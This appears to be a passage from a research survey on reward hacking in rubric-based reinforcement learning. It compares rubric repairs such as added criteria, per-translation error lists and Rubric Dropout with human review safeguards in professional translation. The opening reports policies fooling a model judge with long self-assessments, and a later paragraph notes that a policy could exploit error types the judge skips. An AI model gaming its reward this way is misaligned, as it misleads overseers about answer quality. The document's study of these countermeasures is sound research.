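Designers can write a criterion against a trick they already know. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies in that experiment learned to fool the judge by adding long assessments of their own work. He, Li and colleagues added criteria to discourage such behaviour. The model improved by 6.7 percentage points on their benchmark, but they had also trained the judge and the model that wrote the rubrics, so this figure doesn't show how much the extra criteria contributed.

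A rubric that lists only known tricks leaves the policy free to find new ones. A broader criterion, like the catch-all categories in MQM, may cover more of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one that required every answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with groups.

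These gains are partly to be expected, because the added criterion closely resembles the ones used to measure appropriateness. The training judge also applied the added criterion badly. When a stronger model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed this criterion, it passed about half of them.

### Choosing error types for each translation

For translation, *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rubric to each case. The system predicts which MQM categories are relevant to a source sentence and its translation, then gives the judge a shorter or longer list of error types to look for. It also tries to recognize correct translations and skip them.

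With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the results for Chinese–English were:

| Error types given to the judge | Share of wrong words found | Share of marked words that were wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 18.2% | 27.2 |
| Fixed short list | 65.6% | 14.8% | 24.2 |
| Fixed full list | 76.5% | 10.9% | 19.1 |
| Chosen for each translation | 69.8% | 22.3% | 33.8 |

The full list helped the judge find more errors but also led it to mark many more correct words as errors. This supports MQM's advice to check as few error types as the job allows. Choosing the list for each translation gave the best balance, though more than three quarters of the words marked as errors were correct.

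Xu and colleagues tested the system only for finding errors. Using it as a reward would create two further problems. It skipped 5–6% of the faulty translations because it classified them as correct, and a policy could learn to produce more translations like those. It also chooses the error types after seeing the translation, so two translations of the same sentence could be checked against different lists. *Rubric Dropout* avoids this by applying the same criteria to every answer in a group. A designer could do the same here by choosing the error types from the source and the brief alone.

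### Model judges and professional safeguards

Most of these studies measured success on open-ended answers with stronger model judges, which may miss the same faults as the judges used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers, but by only 8 when a judge from the same family as the training judge scored the same answers. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to apply their rubrics in their tests and GPT-4.1 to evaluate the trained policies, so faults that both models miss would not show up.

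As *Rubric Dropout* argues, a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make that judge's score fall while the training judge's score rises, but the bias might change as the policy's style changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), but did worse in the category "complex responses" (0.45 against 0.57). Long, padded answers might well be similarly hard to judge.

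Translation agencies have people check the work as well. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second person to compare the translation with the source. This reviser can object to or correct faults that no criterion covers. For large jobs, an agency may check a sample of pages that the translator can't predict. Clients may also complain after using a translation, which can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to specify.

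Some of the repairs resemble these safeguards:

| Professional safeguard | Closest test in training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviser | Reviews of rubric changes by Yang and colleagues and Fan and Yoon | Models review the rubric, not each finished answer |
| Unpredictable sampling | *Rubric Dropout* | It samples criteria, not answers |
| Client feedback | New criteria from Rezaei and colleagues | A model notices the problems, not someone who used the answer |

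To reduce gaming, researchers have tested grouped criteria, dropout, revised and repaired rubrics, and penalties added during training. These experiments did not test proposals for human revision, human spot checks or user feedback.

Using a human reviser's verdict as the reward would probably not work well, even if it were affordable. Revisers have blind spots too, as Riley and colleagues' planted errors showed. Translators rarely exploit such weaknesses, partly because, unlike a policy in training, they don't get thousands of scored attempts at the same text. It would be safer to keep the reviser's verdicts out of the reward and use them to decide when to stop training or which criterion to add.
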